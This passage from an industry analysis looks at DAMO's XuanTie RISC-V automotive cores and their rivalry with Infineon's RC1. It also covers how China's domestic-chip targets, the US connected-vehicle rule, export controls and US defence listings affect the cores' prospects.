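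The savings would depend on the software. For a program that controls a brake motor, the compiler can translate the same source code for either core if it supports each core's instructions. The part of the operating system that switches between tasks might need only small changes. But the driver that reads the motor's current depends on the measuring circuit, which the chipmaker designs, so somebody has to write a new driver. A certificate for the compiler may also cover only certain settings, which the supplier would have to check again for the E908A.

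United Automotive Electronic Systems (UAES), a Chinese supplier part-owned by Bosch, makes more than 40 million controllers and smart components a year. Its engineer Ding Feng said UAES had got one domain controller working with RISC-V cores from two designers, three operating systems and three sets of tools. The basic software also ran, including the car's usual networks, fault diagnosis and a watchdog. Ding didn't name the designers, so one of the cores could be a XuanTie.

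UAES found that its RISC-V cores still scored lower than Arm's Cortex-M7, a fast microcontroller core. This differs from Changan's 2022 result, but the two companies may have tested different cores. Ding said computing speed was no longer the main problem, and that the larger differences were in the buses, memory, interrupts and compilers. Infineon's work may improve the compilers for everyone, but each chipmaker has to improve its own buses and memory.

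Infineon will also influence the standards. It is the only chip company leading part of the working group on China's automotive RISC-V standard, and the first foreign company invited to join a government-backed alliance for testing car chips. If the standard follows the RC1 closely, software written for the RC1 should run on other chips that comply. DAMO would then benefit if the E908A supports the required instructions, but might have to revise the core if it doesn't. DAMO's competitors MIPS, Andes and Nuclei attended the Shanghai launch. DAMO isn't on the guest list published by 电子产品世界, but that list is incomplete.

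Carmakers interested in RISC-V might buy from Infineon, which would give them the open instruction set without the risk of using a new supplier. Chipmakers might then see too little demand to license DAMO's E908A. Even a chipmaker that licensed the core at its launch would not have a chip ready until late 2029 if development took three years. Infineon would already be in mass production by then if it kept to the schedule that TrendForce reported.

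Even so, the RC1 will probably help XuanTie more than it hurts, at least in China. Chinese chipmakers already have to compete with Infineon's current chips, whose software only runs on Infineon's instruction set. Once a carmaker moves that software to RISC-V, it can switch to a Chinese chip more easily. Infineon itself promotes RISC-V as a way for carmakers to depend less on one supplier, according to Digital Today. Chery's demand for two or three suppliers also leaves room for a second RISC-V chip, but that chip could just as easily use a core from Nuclei or Andes as one from DAMO.

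### Still no named customer

By early December 2026, seven weeks after the launch, no company had announced a licence for the E908A or a chip that contains it. This is only weak evidence of poor demand, because chipmakers often keep their choice of core secret until they have a product to sell, and a chip takes years to develop.

A customer could still become known well before it has a finished chip. It might name the core when it sends the design to the factory, or DAMO might name a first licensee, as SiFive did with Arkmicro. If neither has happened by the end of 2027, when DAMO plans to launch the C950A, the lack of a named customer will be harder to explain.

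### China's targets for domestic chips

The best argument for a XuanTie chip over an RC1 may be political. Gasgoo reported that Xia Xianzhao, who is helping to write China's automotive RISC-V standard, gives survival as the first reason for choosing the instruction set. He means that Chinese companies must control the technology they depend on and be sure they can keep using it. Yole Group similarly says China aims to build an ecosystem that depends less on Western suppliers. Infineon told Yole that it chose RISC-V because customers wanted it, regardless of region.

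When China began this push, Chinese-made chips had less than 5% of the market for automotive microcontrollers, according to ResearchInChina's *Automotive RISC-V Chip Industry Research Report, 2024*. A traditional car has 50 to 100 microcontrollers and a smart one about twice as many, according to the same report. At 100 per car, Chery alone would need about 200 million a year. If it moved 5% of them to a new supplier, the order would be for 10 million chips, as many automotive chips as Zijing has shipped in total.

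The government's published targets mostly concern standards. In January 2024 China's industry ministry set a goal of more than 30 important standards for car chips by 2025, according to ResearchInChina's *Automotive Microcontroller Unit (MCU) Industry Report, 2024*. Its guidelines also set a goal of more than 70 by 2030. The guidelines cover areas such as reliability and information security, but don't set the number of Chinese chips carmakers must buy.

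The targets for carmakers' purchases of Chinese chips come from unofficial reports rather than a published law or plan. ResearchInChina mentions a target of more than 20% Chinese chips in cars by 2025. Nikkei Asia reported in June 2025 that the government wanted carmakers to reach 100% by 2027 and that several, including SAIC, Geely and Great Wall, were preparing models with only Chinese chips. The 100% target looks out of reach for the whole industry by 2027 because replacing even one chip in a braking system takes so long, but a carmaker could plausibly reach it for a single model.

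RISC-V has some official support. Zhang Yongwei said the new five-year plans for the electronics and car industries include it as a technical route. An alliance of Chinese car-chip companies has set up a RISC-V working group with Dongfeng and Great Wall, according to gmt8press' *Chinese Automobile Chip Innovation Alliance* (2025). Anhui, Chery's home province, has a programme to develop 40 car-chip products and more than ten companies within five years. The first company it selected makes a RISC-V microcontroller, Laoyaoba reported.

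The definition of a Chinese chip is unclear. A microcontroller that a Shanghai company designs around a foreign Arm core and has made in China would probably qualify under most definitions, but an RC1 from Dresden would not. The E908A helps most if carmakers or officials start counting the core's origin too, which no published target requires.

### The US connected-vehicle rule

Using a Chinese core could make a chip harder to sell in the United States, even if it helps the chip sell in China. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian technology in connected passenger vehicles. The rule applies to companies owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of either country, including Alibaba.

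The rule covers vehicle connectivity systems and automated driving systems. Connectivity systems send, receive or process radio signals above 450 megahertz, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Automated driving systems can drive without constant human supervision. The rule bans Chinese hardware and software for connectivity, but only Chinese software for automated driving. Radar, satellite navigation receivers and broadcast radio are exempt.

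The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year. From model year 2027, manufacturers that China controls also may not sell new connected cars with either kind of system in the US without special permission, regardless of who supplied the parts. This matters little to Chery or Leapmotor, which don't sell their cars there, but it matters more to Geely because it controls Volvo Cars, which does.

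The rule was still in force in early 2026, when carmakers were replacing Chinese code to meet it. Software that a Chinese company finished before 17 March 2026 is exempt as long as no Chinese company changes it afterwards. The exemption probably won't help the E908A, which DAMO launched seven months after that date and will presumably keep updating.

A gateway that only passes messages between the brakes, doors and dashboard has no radio, so it would probably fall outside the rule. But some cars combine the gateway with the unit that connects to the mobile network. The rule counts microcontrollers and systems on a chip as connectivity hardware if they directly enable that connection, so the chip in such a unit could easily qualify.

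The rule bans hardware that a Chinese company "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied". A chip sold by a Chinese chipmaker clearly meets that test. It is less clear whether a German company's chip built around an E908A core does, because DAMO would have designed only part of it and the rule sets no minimum share. A lawyer could argue that the German company designed the hardware, or that DAMO did because the processor is the part that matters most.

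| Part in a non-Chinese brand's car | Likely treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Connectivity unit with a Chinese company's chip | ban from model year 2030 |
| Connectivity unit with a non-Chinese chip and an E908A core | unclear |
| Separate gateway without a radio | probably no ban |
| Self-driving computer with a C950A chip | no hardware ban, but Chinese driving software is banned |

A company can ask the Commerce Department for an opinion before it imports the part. Most would probably choose another core, since a licence fee of a few million yuan is small compared with the risk of losing the American market. Any self-test programs DAMO supplies with the E908A are a smaller worry, because the rule exempts firmware, meaning software that mainly controls its own hardware.

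The Commerce Department says China could use connected cars to collect data about drivers and infrastructure, or to control cars remotely. China's government replies that the US has shown no evidence, stretches the idea of national security and discriminates against Chinese companies. The department argues that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to cooperate, so it didn't need to find a hidden function in any particular product. That concern is reasonable for a modem, which can send data out of the car. It is weaker for a processor core whose design files the chipmaker can inspect, although GhostWrite shows how long a serious flaw can go unnoticed. China has taken a similar view of foreign cars, and in 2021 it kept Teslas out of some military sites because of their cameras.

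### Who could manufacture a C950A chip

US limits on chip manufacturing hardly affect the E908A, because car microcontrollers mostly use 28-nanometre or older processes, which Chinese factories can provide. The limits affect the C950A more, because Alibaba verified the C950 on a 5-nanometre process, and the companies that offer such processes in large volumes depend on American technology.

Under another rule from January 2025, the Commerce Department presumes that a chip made for a Chinese customer on a process of 16 nanometres or below is a data-centre AI chip, which needs an export licence. The manufacturer can rebut this by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory used in AI chips, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The manufacturer or an approved company must also package the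 chip outside China.

Self-driving chips fall on both sides of this limit. Nvidia's Orin has 17 billion transistors, so a Chinese company could probably have a chip of that size made by TSMC. Nvidia announced Thor with 77 billion, nearly twice the 2029 limit. The CPU cores account for only some of these transistors, and the accelerator uses much of the rest. A chipmaker that wants to use the C950A may have to choose a smaller accelerator or put two chips on the board, as some carmakers did with Orin. Two chips each stay under the limit, but they cost more and need a fast connection between them.

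The alternative is a Chinese factory. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can make chips at around 7 nanometres, but export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines. It therefore has to expose each fine layer several times, which raises costs and the number of defective chips. Its capacity is also limited, and it has many other customers. A C950A made on SMIC's process would be larger and probably slower than one made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

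The US says these limits keep advanced computing from China's military. It tightened the checks on manufacturers after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei AI processor. China calls the limits an abuse of export controls that disrupts the global chip supply. The controls can also help DAMO. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its fastest Neoverse V designs because it didn't expect to get export licences. If Chinese chipmakers face the same problem with the automotive V3AE, they could still buy it inside Nvidia's Thor but couldn't build their own chips with it, and the C950A would have much less competition.

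### The Pentagon's list

The US Defense Department keeps a list of what it considers Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 law. On 13 February 2026 it posted a new version that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. In November 2025 the Financial Times had reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of giving the Chinese military technical help against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation, said there was no basis for a listing and threatened legal action. China's government objected to such lists as discriminatory.

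A listing mainly limits what the department itself can buy. From 30 June 2026 it may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through others. The law exempts components, and that exemption would probably cover a DAMO core in a vehicle's chip. American companies can still trade with a listed company, and chipmakers can still license its designs, but banks, investors and cautious customers often avoid listed companies. The department revises the list every year, so a chipmaker that sells to the US military would need to check the current version before signing with DAMO.

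The Commerce Department's Entity List could do far more damage. Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed company with American technology, and sometimes with foreign products made using it. If Alibaba were listed, DAMO could lose access to American software for designing and checking processors. A carmaker that expects support for the E908A until 2040 has to consider that risk, just as a Chinese carmaker has to consider whether it will always be able to buy from Infineon.
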